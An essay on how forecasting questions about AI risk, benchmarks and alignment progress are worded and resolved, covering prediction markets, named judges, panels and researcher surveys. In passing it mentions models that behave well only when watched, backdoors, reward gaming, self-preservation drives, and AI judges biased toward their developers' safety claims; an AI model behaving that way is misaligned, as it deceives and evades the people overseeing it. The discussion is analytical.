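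The survey had closed long before the ruling changed, so nobody could act on the confusion. In a market, traders would have spent the summer of 2025 guessing whether the organisers would change their minds. Metaculus hosted copies of the questions and also resolved those on cybersecurity and autonomy as yes. On the CBRN version of Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), nine early forecasters gave a median of 40%, and at another point Metaculus displayed a forecast of 10%. The lower figure could reflect doubts about the models, about OpenAI's candour or about how Metaculus staff would read the wording.

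### Forecasting what a company will admit

Several of the respondents who explained their forecasts in writing expected AI companies to avoid reporting bad news about their own models. They had grounds for this, because OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed it to release a model only if the model's rating with safeguards was Medium or below. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the test results, had given o3-mini the same ratings with and without safeguards "to err on the side of caution". If the group had done the same for a model rated High without safeguards, OpenAI could not have released it.

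A forecast on such a question combines a judgement about what the model will be able to do with a judgement about how OpenAI will rate it. One forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that a model reaches the High level and a 60% chance that OpenAI would then say so, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Another might see only a 20% chance that the model reaches that level, but be certain that OpenAI would report it, and see a 12.5% chance that OpenAI would rate the model High as a precaution if it fell short. Her forecast is also 30%, from 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125. A reader of the survey would see the same forecast from both, even though they disagree sharply about how dangerous AI will become.

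Epoch AI thinks suspicion of OpenAI explains at most a small part of the CBRN miss. It argues that respondents would have had the same reason to doubt the company in every category, yet their median forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy were above 50%. It puts more weight on a mistake about the technology, in which many respondents considered whether a model could invent a new threat but gave too little thought to whether it could help a beginner make a known one.

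The argument from the other categories is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions asked about Medium, a rating that still allowed OpenAI to release the model. The CBRN and persuasion questions asked about High, the level at which restrictions began, so a forecaster suspicious of OpenAI's ratings should have lowered those two forecasts more. The median forecasts were 30% and 40% for the High questions and 60% and 65% for the Medium questions. Suspicion could account for that gap, but the simpler view that High is harder to reach accounts for it equally well, and the few written explanations don't show which is right.

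The April revision also changed the company's incentives. Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a High model once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on those terms. The company probably had less reason to avoid reporting a High rating than it did when people answered the survey. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's incentives correctly in January would have relied on rules that no longer applied by the summer.

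### Rulings on the benchmarks

The survey's five benchmark questions asked for the best score any AI system would achieve by the end of the year. They look safer than questions about a company's ratings, but the organisers still had to make several decisions that affected the answers.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Binksmith and colleagues had to decide how many attempts to allow. They rejected the 71.7% score that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model before releasing it because, by their account, it counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts worked. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. They accepted only first attempts, reasoning that a programmer fixing a bug cannot normally see the hidden tests that determine the score.

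They applied a different rule to RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research from the evaluation group METR. The best score at the end of 2024 came from giving a model 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and keeping the best result. This is defensible because an engineer trying to speed up a program can time each version herself, and the 128 attempts cost less than paying a person. But each question needed its own rule, and a forecaster who applied one question's rule to the other would have been badly wrong.

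The RE-Bench question asked for the best average score over the original seven tasks, where 1 is the level of a strong human solution. The median forecast of 1.1 was close to the final answer of 1.13, but this doesn't establish that the forecast was accurate, because the answer came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the tasks. If the model had averaged 0.5 on the two missing tasks, its overall score would have been (5 × 1.13 + 2 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.95, and if it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. Epoch AI adds that other models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

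A gap of the same kind hardly mattered on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The final score of 82% came from Anthropic, which had set up only 39 of them. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32. The full score would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing challenge, and that difference is too small to affect any reasonable forecast.

Cybench had a more serious problem at the start. The organisers told respondents that the best existing score was 35%, but they had missed a score of 45% that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had found when testing OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the figure respondents saw. The same rise from the correct figure would have given 72%, halving the 20-point gap between forecast and result.

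Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way, but the missed result complicates Epoch AI's explanation of the gap. Its analyst guessed that one of the two main causes was that respondents overestimated how likely companies were to hide high scores on a hacking test. If the wrong starting figure explains much of the error, distrust of the companies contributed less than he supposed.

The revenue question also had an outdated baseline. It put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI. The total at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

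Another difference appeared on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had commissioned Epoch AI to write. The survey's starting score of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final score came from Epoch AI's. When Epoch AI tested o3, the best score was 18.7%. Different test conditions could account for some of this gap, but comparing a developer's starting score with an outsider's final score measures the change of tester as well as the progress. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, altered most of its tasks in July 2025, while the forecasts were open, so the final score did not measure quite what the respondents had forecast.

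### Questions that could survive a new framework

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces the 2026 edition of the survey, which covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do. One question is about METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the programming tasks a model can complete 50% of the time. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the question and includes a fallback rule. If METR releases a clear successor to its task set, with comparable difficulty at each length, the new set determines the answer. Cotra noted in her 2026 forecasts that METR was already working on new tasks because the old ones were too short for the best models, so the resolver would probably need the rule. The resolver would still have to decide what counts as "comparable".

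Eli Lifland, who made the resolution decisions for the 2025 survey and chose its scoring method, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. This is a modest safeguard, but it is better than the arrangement on Manifold, where a user bet on the "weak AGI" market he would resolve himself.

When a company controls the ratings, a question's author can specify which version of the scale applies. The CBRN question could have asked whether a model would be High "as OpenAI defined that level on 18 December 2023". This protects the question if the company keeps a word but changes its meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company applied its safeguards for High cybersecurity capability to a general-purpose model for the first time. That rating used the 2025 definition of High, which differs from the 2024 one. The author also has to say which document she means.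 In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It covers "harmful manipulation", which is similar to the persuasion category the company had dropped, and explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

A company that moves to a new scale won't keep rating models on the old one, so a question that freezes the old definition needs a named resolver who can compare later evidence with the frozen text. Letting the question resolve no if the company abandons the scale would be simpler, but the company could then cause a no by issuing a new document. This matters most for questions about the top rating, Critical, because OpenAI has said it expects to revise the framework again before any of its models reaches that level. Such questions will probably outlast the present definition.

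With an outside assessor, the company no longer controls the result, but it still controls access. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside testers when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and outside testing is "available and feasible". A question that depends on a government institute's report could therefore stay unresolved for years without one, as the Loebner criterion has without a contest. The question writer can reduce that risk by naming a second assessor and the date it would take over. The same applies to alignment tests that developers run on their own models.

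A question writer can also ask about the ability itself. For biological risk, the question could use a published trial in which people with one introductory biology course attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need the relevant skills. Half would have the AI model and half would have only the tools available in 2021, the comparison OpenAI uses in version 2 of its framework. The question could resolve yes if the group with the model completed at least twice as many tasks. Such a trial is expensive and tests only a substitute for the real danger, but OpenAI could not change the answer by rewriting its framework.

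A survey like AI Digest's would probably be most informative if it had separate questions about the rating and the ability, and a third on whether OpenAI would give the rating if the ability were present. Medians of 50% for the ability and 30% for the rating would show that respondents expected OpenAI to withhold the rating, and the third question would show how strongly they expected it.

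## Has alignment succeeded? The market that let one critic decide

A question writer who doesn't want an AI company to rate itself can leave the decision to somebody the company doesn't control. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what their developers intend. A user called jcb then opened the Manifold market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* with Yudkowsky as the judge. He is one of the field's best-known pessimists and has long argued that AI of this kind would probably kill everyone.

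### How the closure of a team settled the market

The market would resolve yes if Yudkowsky came to believe that the team had reached its goal. jcb would judge this from Yudkowsky's public statements, and would wait past July 2027 if his view was still unclear. The market would resolve no if the team dissolved, reorganised or turned to research unlikely to solve alignment, unless Yudkowsky thought it had already succeeded. He could also choose a percentage, such as 10%, which would pay holders of yes a tenth of the full amount.

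In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. A trader called Joshua, who had bet 10,000 units of play money on "no", asked whether the market could now resolve. Although jcb would have preferred to hear from Yudkowsky directly, one of his retweets seemed clear enough. On 20 May jcb resolved the market to "no" and invited Yudkowsky to object if this was wrong.

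Yudkowsky was the resolution source and jcb the resolver, but neither had to assess any alignment research. To resolve the market, jcb needed only a sign that Yudkowsky didn't think the team had solved the problem in under a year, which few people would have doubted.

The no was fair as an answer about the team, since a team that no longer exists can't meet a deadline, but it was little evidence about whether alignment had been solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. If a solution had been found there, the market would still have resolved no. The word "reorganizes" made the clause even broader. If OpenAI had doubled the team's budget and moved it to another department, a literal reading would have supported a no.

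A similar Manifold market, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, had resolved no three days earlier. Its author was the judge and promised not to bet. A breakthrough had to matter about as much for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did for deep learning. One example was finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it so that the model makes a chosen mistake. The author would accept other breakthroughs on an "I know it when I see it" basis, but the question would also resolve no if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised first. The market resolved under that rule, so the author never had to make this judgement.

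Traders in both markets were therefore forecasting OpenAI's internal organisation as well as its research. If the team has a 60% chance of surviving until the deadline, and a 5% chance of satisfying the judge if it does, the right price is 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%. A rumour that halves traders' estimate of the team's chance of survival also halves the price, even though nobody has learned anything about alignment.

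Metaculus's conditional pair format can separate the two. People forecast a question twice, once assuming that another question resolves yes and once assuming that it resolves no, and Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption proves false. If jcb's question had taken this form, with the team's survival as the assumption, the team's closure would have annulled the forecasts of what it would achieve by 2027. Those forecasts would have gone unscored, but nobody would now mistake a no next to Yudkowsky's name for his verdict on four years of research.

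The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* has the same goal and deadline, but it depends on an announcement by OpenAI, so the team's closure did not settle it. NMorrison opened it on the day OpenAI introduced the team, and in June 2026 its 218 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. OpenAI would be both the subject of the question and the source of the evidence, as it was for its own risk ratings.

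The reverse question has a similar weakness. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* requires an official statement or a clear consensus among the company's leaders, and otherwise resolves no on 1 January 2031. OpenAI could therefore produce the reassuring answer by keeping quiet. The question's example of a lack of consensus is Sutskever publicly contradicting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2028, but Sutskever left the company in 2024.

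### The case for a named judge

Researchers have no agreed test for whether someone has solved alignment. A checklist from 2023 would have had to specify experiments on systems not yet built, and a developer could have trained its models to pass them. A competent judge can consider unforeseen results, or evidence that a model behaves well only when there are signs that people are watching. She can also recognise that a renamed team is the same team.

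The critic's opinion may also be what the reader needs. A researcher deciding how to spend the next two years wants to know which approaches will look worthwhile afterwards to people whose judgement she trusts. She can't learn that from a forecast of benchmark scores, however cleanly it resolves.

A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that many questions would never get asked if every author had to write criteria as precisely as Metaculus requires. Naming a judge instead lets someone ask about alignment in two paragraphs.

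A known sceptic has a further advantage, because her yes would be strong evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a team has solved alignment. A strict critic would say yes in half of the cases where it had, and in 1% of the cases where it had not. After her yes, the probability of success is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72%.

If the company itself would announce success in 95% of cases where alignment had succeeded and 20% of cases where it hadn't, its announcement would raise the probability of success only to 20%.

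The same strictness means that a "no" from her tells us almost nothing, since it lowers the probability only from 5% to 2.6%. It also keeps the price low whatever happens in the research. One trader in the Superalignment market couldn't think of any uncertain market that deserved a lower percentage. If traders think a judge will never say "yes", they have no reason to follow the research. Someone whose verdict is uncertain would make a better judge, even if a "yes" from that person would convince fewer people.

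### Predicting the judge

When a market has a named judge, traders need to know what the judge will count. A commenter, Martin Randall, asked jcb whether the "core technical challenges" were those that Yudkowsky saw or those that OpenAI saw. The two might disagree, for example, about whether getting an AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system, is a technical problem or a political one. After jcb chose Yudkowsky's view, Randall suggested that the market might already resolve no, since OpenAI was pursuing the challenges as it saw them. Randall had a point, given the wording, but jcb replied that the clause was meant for a team that had stopped working directly on alignment, and would have been very hesitant to resolve early on Randall's grounds even if Yudkowsky had asked.

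Judges also change their minds. According to Transformer, the alignment researchers Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Dalrymple have become much more optimistic about alignment, while Yudkowsky still fears that there isn't enough time. If a market in 2023 had named either of them as its judge, it would probably have moved a long way on the same evidence that didn't persuade Yudkowsky. That is fine if the evidence changed the judge's mind, but forecasters can't easily tell in advance whether a judge will respond to evidence, to friends or to a new employer.

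The rules placed no limits on trading by Yudkowsky or jcb. Joshua's request was open and reasonable, but he stood to gain from it, and the resolver would have had to discount it if the outcome had been less clear. Someone with real money at stake could have done much more to sway the judge, such as funding research he admired or sending him a selective account of the results.

Randall also asked what would happen if Yudkowsky died. jcb answered that the market would be void, and that jcb would have to think about whether to accept a successor if Yudkowsky wanted to appoint one. Voiding the market is better than defaulting to no, which would pay one side for a death, but it still helps whoever is losing, because they get their stake back. Metaculus does not allow questions that aim to predict an individual's death, and a long-running market with a single judge is closer to such a question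 than its author probably intends.

### Researchers who judge for themselves

Authors can avoid interpreting someone else's retweets by resolving a question on their own later opinion. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau did this in Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should*. The question was whether he would think more of the field should work on aligning AI systems that do AI research than on any other problem. He sold his small stake in yes, promised not to trade again and took some weeks to decide.

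Pfau's opinion did not fit either answer well. He considered the problem very important but doubted that it could absorb as many researchers as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which pointed to no. But his criteria also counted theoretical work whose most likely first application was automated research, and interpretability might be used that way if it succeeded. He decided that the question was meant more narrowly, called it "very hard" to resolve, and chose no as "marginally better". He had removed the financial conflict by selling his stake, and he ruled against the side he had once held, but neither made such a close judgement easier. A percentage would have reported his view more accurately than yes or no.

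In October 2022 a forum user called tailcalled opened four markets, each on whether tailcalled would think after four years that a particular alignment research programme had achieved something important. Manifold's *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved* covers John Wentworth's programme, which rests on the idea that any mind studying the world will arrive at many of the same simple concepts. This might make an AI system's thinking easier to read. Unless the answer was obvious, tailcalled planned to ask respected researchers for advice, such as Wentworth, who knows the work better than anyone but also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict.

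To make the verdicts easier to predict, tailcalled offered to say whether particular past results would have counted as achievements. Tailcalled also made a rough guess that the four programmes would produce 2.2 findings between them in four years, or 0.55 each. If findings arrive at random at that rate, a programme has a 1 − e^(−0.55) = 42% chance of at least one. By September 2024, with just over two years left, a programme that had produced nothing so far would have had about a 25% chance. The market then stood at 27%. The match could easily be luck, since the guess was an average over four different programmes, but estimates like this give traders something to reason from.

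Worked examples help in the same way. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is about a programme that Paul Christiano led at the Alignment Research Center. The question would resolve to no if the research produced only a limited technique that worked in toy settings but could not detect backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in the language model Llama 2. The question's author also promised not to bet. Yet a public claim by Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment would be enough for a yes, so he could settle a question about a programme he led.

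### A standing panel

In 2019 Parallel Forecast, a small forecasting organisation, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would resolve questions for any forecasting project. Its organisers wanted at least five members from a range of organisations, who would decide by majority vote. One of their examples was a forecast from 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The methods existed by 2020, but nobody had bothered to build the program. The council could judge whether someone could have built it. The same kind of judgement would have helped with the tests that kept the question on weakly general AI open. The council could also judge how plausible an alignment proposal looked after three years.

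A panel is easier to predict than one of its members. If each of five members independently has a 70% chance of voting yes, the majority votes yes 84% of the time. A panel can also still decide if a member resigns, and an interested party has to persuade three people instead of one. The organisers noted that they could pick the voters for each case at random, which would make lobbying harder, at least if they kept the names secret until the vote. Members also couldn't buy extra votes, unlike the token holders who settle Polymarket disputes.

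A careful forecaster would have worried about two features of the design. Members didn't have to give reasons, so people couldn't learn the panel's standards from its past decisions. The organisers might also prepare a briefing for the vote, and members would probably have relied on it heavily because they had only about two hours for a whole batch of questions. The council's request form did guard against a different problem by requiring that forecasters know the exact wording members would see.

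The organisers planned a trial round of about a year, and there is little sign that the council continued after it. But *Long list of AI questions*, a later collection, still proposes resolution councils for subjective judgements, and Metaculus has its own Resolution Councils. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement, which allows the question to be resolved but can leave forecasters with a judge whose views they have never studied.

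Metaculus relies on its staff to resolve ordinary questions and rejects most that would take them more than about 15 minutes. No serious assessment of alignment research could be that quick, so its questions about alignment will mostly be about announcements and surveys, except for any it considers important enough for a council.

### AI models as judges

The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey plans to consult three leading AI models before resolving Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase*. He will ask them whether nine in ten of the top AI developers accept one clear plan for keeping further development safe. The market is due to resolve one year after Metaculus decides that AGI has arrived, and McCluskey will void it if that hasn't happened by 2050. Ten traders had put the chance of a consensus at 35% by October 2025.

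McCluskey has published the prompt he intends to use. It defines a plan as safe if at least two-thirds of well-informed people agree that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and that delaying AI for more safety research would do little to reduce the danger. To count as clear, the plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the Moon landing. The models must interpret the prompt as people would have understood it in March 2025. This is a sensible precaution because the question may run for decades, and "safe" could come to mean something much weaker in that time.

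Traders can run a public prompt on today's models as often as they like and change the facts to see which ones matter, which they can't do with a human judge. But they can't run it on the models that will resolve the market, which McCluskey will choose according to his impression of their fairness and their access to recent news. In March 2025 he would have used the search tool Perplexity with Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity again with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Because two of the three judges would have shared a search tool, misleading search results could have affected both.

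The bigger problem is that the judges would be products of the companies whose plan they were assessing. A developer could influence the market without knowing about it, because a model it trained to speak well of its safety work might do so here. Outsiders could publish favourable articles for the models to find. The prompt also asks for an answer that reflects the beliefs of AIs that helped create the most capable systems, so AI systems are part of the subject.

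McCluskey has promised not to trade. He will check the models' answers against discussions among human experts, and he expects forecasts of catastrophe to be falling if a yes is correct. These checks make the arrangement much safer, but they leave the final decision to him. A trader who expects the models to answer yes still has to guess what McCluskey will do if the human experts seem to disagree.

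### A survey of alignment experts in 2029

A large survey depends least on any one person. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) concerns the share who will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. The question came out of a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains that participants imagined AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before. They narrowed the results to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among them. Metaculus combines the forecasts into an index of readiness for AGI that runs from −100 to 100, so nobody has to define "readiness" and no single answer determines the index.

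The median forecast rose from 24% in late January 2025 to 31% in July and 41% in September, then fell to 20% by June 2026. Only 37 people had taken part by then, so a few of them could have caused much of the movement. In July 2025 the forecasters as a group gave only a 50% chance that the answer would fall between 16% and 52%.

Some of that uncertainty is probably about who will count as an expert. Suppose that in 2029, 60% of alignment researchers at AI companies consider the techniques sufficient, but only 15% of those elsewhere do. The survey result would be 51% if 80% of respondents came from companies, but 24% if only 20% did. Companies could raise the figure without persuading anybody, by hiring more alignment researchers who already consider the techniques sufficient.

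*Community polls on alignment controversies II* shows how broad the category of "alignment researchers" can be. Its 2026 panel of 15 included the blogger Scott Alexander, Jeff Sebo of New York University, and David Manheim, who argues for resolving questions by their intent. With so few panelists, one changed answer moves the result by almost seven percentage points. A reader also complained that vague wording made the answers hard to interpret. The word "sufficient" carries the same risk, since a respondent could consider today's techniques good enough for the models in use but hopeless for superintelligence.

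Someone also has to run the survey in 2029 and publish it in time. Metaculus has scheduled the resolution for 15 January 2030, two weeks after forecasting closes, although its staff don't treat such dates as binding. An author could deal with most of these problems by specifying the exact wording, an organisation that has agreed to run the survey, and the people to be surveyed, for example everyone who published at least two alignment papers at named conferences in 2027 and 2028. Companies could still influence who publishes, but they would have to start years before the survey.

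## When will most AI researchers share safety concerns? The 2020 Shah question

A survey of alignment specialists leaves out most of the people who build AI. In July 2020 Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted to forecast when that wider group would share the specialists' worries. Ought, a research organisation that built forecasting tools, published his question on LessWrong and offered prizes for predicting how his own forecast would change. Shah's question was an *expert stance question*, a question about what a named expert or group of experts will later believe or say.

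### An imaginary round of interviews

Shah imagined talking every year to 2,000 top AI researchers, the thousand best paid in industry and the thousand most cited in academia. After each conversation, he would answer three yes/no questions.

- Is the researcher's work related to AGI? Work on AGI safety counts.
- Does the researcher broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
- Does the researcher agree that at least one concern remains unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI before solving it?

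He would then calculate

share = (yes, yes, yes) / (yes, any, any),

which is the proportion of AGI-related researchers who both understand the concerns and would wait. The question asks how many years it will take for this share to reach one half. If it never does, perhaps because a superintelligent system kills everyone first or turns out to be harmless, the answer is "after 2100".

For the second question, Shah would have looked for three ideas in 2020. One was reward gaming, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The third was the difficulty of teaching a machine human values. He would not have asked about inner alignment (whether a trained system has the goals its training was meant to give it), because the safety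 community hadn't yet agreed that it was important. The standard could therefore change with the community's opinions. If the community had reached that agreement in 2024, a researcher who passed in 2023 could have failed a year later without changing her views.

Shah cared about the answer because he thought the adoption of safety measures depended on it. A safer technique usually has some disadvantage for a company, which safety researchers call the "alignment tax". Managers will accept it only if they believe the danger is real, and they get their views on the danger from senior researchers. Governments considering regulation would probably defer to prestigious experts too. Shah said he was more excited to learn what influences researchers' opinions than to learn the date.

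### Three phrases that forecasters read differently

Jacob Pfau, who later resolved a Manifold market on his own opinion, went through a list of the 20 most cited AI researchers. He judged that about nine did work related to AGI and guessed that seven of those nine would say yes to the third question, so he gave a 65% chance that the share would reach one half within a couple of years. He then noticed that he had misread the denominator and counted only the researchers who understood the concerns.

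Suppose 100 researchers do AGI-related work, 60 of them understand the concerns, and 40 of those 60 would wait. Shah's formula gives 40/100 = 40%, which is still below the threshold. Pfau's reading gives 40/60 = 67%, which would mean researchers passed the threshold some time ago. After correcting himself, Pfau estimated the current share at 25% to 33%. A numerical example in the question would have prevented the misreading.

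The phrase "related to AGI" caused a larger disagreement. Ethan Perez, another entrant, had found that reinforcement learning researchers, who train systems by rewarding them, often accepted safety concerns, while language researchers hardly knew about them. Among the 100 most cited language researchers, he recognised only one who was probably sympathetic. As an invented example, if 240 of 400 reinforcement learning researchers pass all three tests and 50 of 1,000 other researchers do, a narrow reading that counts only the first group gives 60%, and a broad reading that counts both gives 290/1,400 = 21%. One commenter thought the phrase ruled out most mainstream AI researchers. Pfau put a 75% chance on Shah meaning it broadly, and Shah later confirmed that he did.

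Another commenter asked what counted as building superintelligent AGI. If it included theoretical work that might one day help, almost nobody would agree to stop, since anyone doing such work who agreed would be admitting to being irresponsible. If it meant the last stage of training a working system, the commenter hoped that well over half would already agree to wait. Shah meant the last stage. But he had announced that he wouldn't reply until the contest closed and that people should assume whatever they thought he would assume, so entrants were partly forecasting his definitions.

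Shah never planned to hold the interviews. At half an hour each, 2,000 interviews would take 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. Nobody can now establish what he would have concluded from them in 2020, so the question can't be resolved for that year or any later one. In November 2020, LessWrong users could forecast a yes/no version, on whether more than half of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns by 2030. It used Shah's definition of agreement and added a deadline, but nobody had committed to doing the interviews for that version either.

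### Leaving out the effect of asking

Shah told entrants to interpret the question reasonably. For example, he would ignore an argument that his imaginary survey would annoy researchers and so turn them against safety, even if it was true, because it concerned the survey rather than the spirit of the question. This was an early attempt to rule out one kind of subject influence, in which researchers change their opinions because they are being surveyed.

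The clause works for an imaginary survey, where Shah can assume that the interviews don't affect opinions, but a real survey would record opinions that several years of interviews may have changed. An Ought employee estimated that a researcher with no knowledge of safety could learn enough to pass the second test in 30 minutes of reading, and Shah thought an hour was about right. Suppose 30% of researchers understand the concerns at first, and each year's interviews prompt a tenth of those who don't to read up on them. After five rounds, 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁵ = 59% would understand, even without any other developments in AI.

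Pfau pointed out that people already ask prominent researchers about AI safety, which gives those researchers a reason to read about it. Shah expected this effect to be minor, but moved his forecast slightly earlier because of it. His clause didn't exclude it, so forecasters had to count the effect of everyone's questions except his own. The instruction is coherent, but no real survey could separate the effect of his questions from the effect of other people's.

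*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence on how much a survey can persuade. Field gave AI experts one of four short passages to read and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that avoided the subject. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Being asked once probably changes few minds about whether to wait. It could still affect Shah's second test, since a person can learn what reward gaming is without worrying about it. The simplest protection is to interview different people each year. At 200 a year, a pool of 2,000 researchers would last a decade.

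### A contest to predict a change of mind

Because the interviews would never take place, Ought scored entrants against Shah's revised forecast, which he would make within weeks. He spent about half an hour on his first forecast, the *prior*, and published it with his reasoning. Entrants posted arguments and predicted what he would forecast after reading them all. He planned to spend two to five hours on the revised forecast, the *posterior*.

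| When most AGI researchers agree | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Already true in 2020 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Later, but by 2100 | 64.9% | 57% |
| After 2100 or never | 35% | 40% |

For his prior, Shah assumed that AI would reach roughly human-level reasoning around 2040. He expected a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to change minds, a few years before that, and thought its lesson would spread through the field in one to ten years. This gave a probability of about 35% by 2040 and 30% for the rest of the century. Ought called the posterior a bit more optimistic and more uncertain. "More uncertain" fits better, since the probability of "after 2100 or never" also rose.

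The change from 0.1% to 3% looks small, but it mattered a great deal for the scoring. Ought used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If Shah's final probabilities are *p* and an entrant's are *q*, the usual form is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the possible answers, and it is zero when the two match. With only the three rows above, an entrant who submitted Shah's prior unchanged would get

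0.03 ln(0.03/0.001) + 0.57 ln(0.57/0.649) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.081.

Raising "already true" to 3% and taking the difference from the middle row cuts this to 0.005. The real contest divided the years more finely, but noticing that 0.1% was too low clearly helped a lot. Shah agreed that he had been far too confident. He had remembered meaning to write 1%, and was surprised to find 0.1% when he reread his notes.

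Perez won the accuracy prize with a forecast that went against his own view. He thought the arguments favoured a date about five years later than Shah's prior, but most of the other comments were more optimistic than Shah, so he predicted that Shah would become more optimistic too. He quadrupled the probability for 2020–2022 and made modest changes elsewhere, judging partly by the number of comments and the votes they had received. A single prize for the best entry is also not a proper scoring rule, so it can reward entrants for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Another entrant put 5% on "already true" while personally believing 10%, and explained that he was roughly maximising his chance of coming first rather than his expected accuracy.

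Shah was the subject of this contest, its resolution source and, in effect, its resolver, and Ought invited people to influence him. It offered a second $200 prize for comments that changed his thinking. Shah rated each comment from 0 to 5, and Ought drew the winner at random, with chances proportional to the ratings. Pfau won even though he had misread the denominator. An entrant could predict a large change and then write the comment that caused it. That would be a serious flaw in a betting market, but Ought intended people to influence Shah because it wanted to find out what he would believe if he had more evidence and arguments.

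Ought hoped that Shah could eventually examine the arguments fully for only one question in ten. For the other nine, he would skim the arguments and adopt the predicted posterior as his own view. Forecasters wouldn't know which questions he would check, so they would have to take all of them seriously. But on the unchecked questions, the prediction would determine the opinion it was supposed to predict, so the method is safe only if forecasters care more about their scores than about what Shah believes. Questions about how a panel of experts will vote rely on a similar assumption.

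### What researchers say when somebody asks

Some entrants looked for evidence in existing surveys. One cited a 2012–13 survey in which 36% of 72 people at AGI workshops expected human-level machine intelligence to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Shah didn't find this very persuasive. He replied that many people think any powerful technology calls for care, and will say that safety matters without much idea of why.

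Field's results suggest that Shah was right to insist on his second test. Of the 111 experts in the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. If Shah had required familiarity with that concept, at most 37% could have met his criteria, which is less than half. But 51% expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea without the label. An interviewer could discover in conversation that someone understood the idea, but a checklist of terms would not show this.

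The wording matters even for questions that seem to mean the same thing. In the best-known example, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports combined forecasts of a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

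Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ so much. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and respondents had also just tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Either difference could have affected the answers. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the gap was not peculiar to one sample.

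The questions also differed in format. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The others gave the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. A question writer who asks when "the typical AI researcher" expects such machines therefore has to specify the format as well as the definition, or the resolver can choose between dates 17 years apart.

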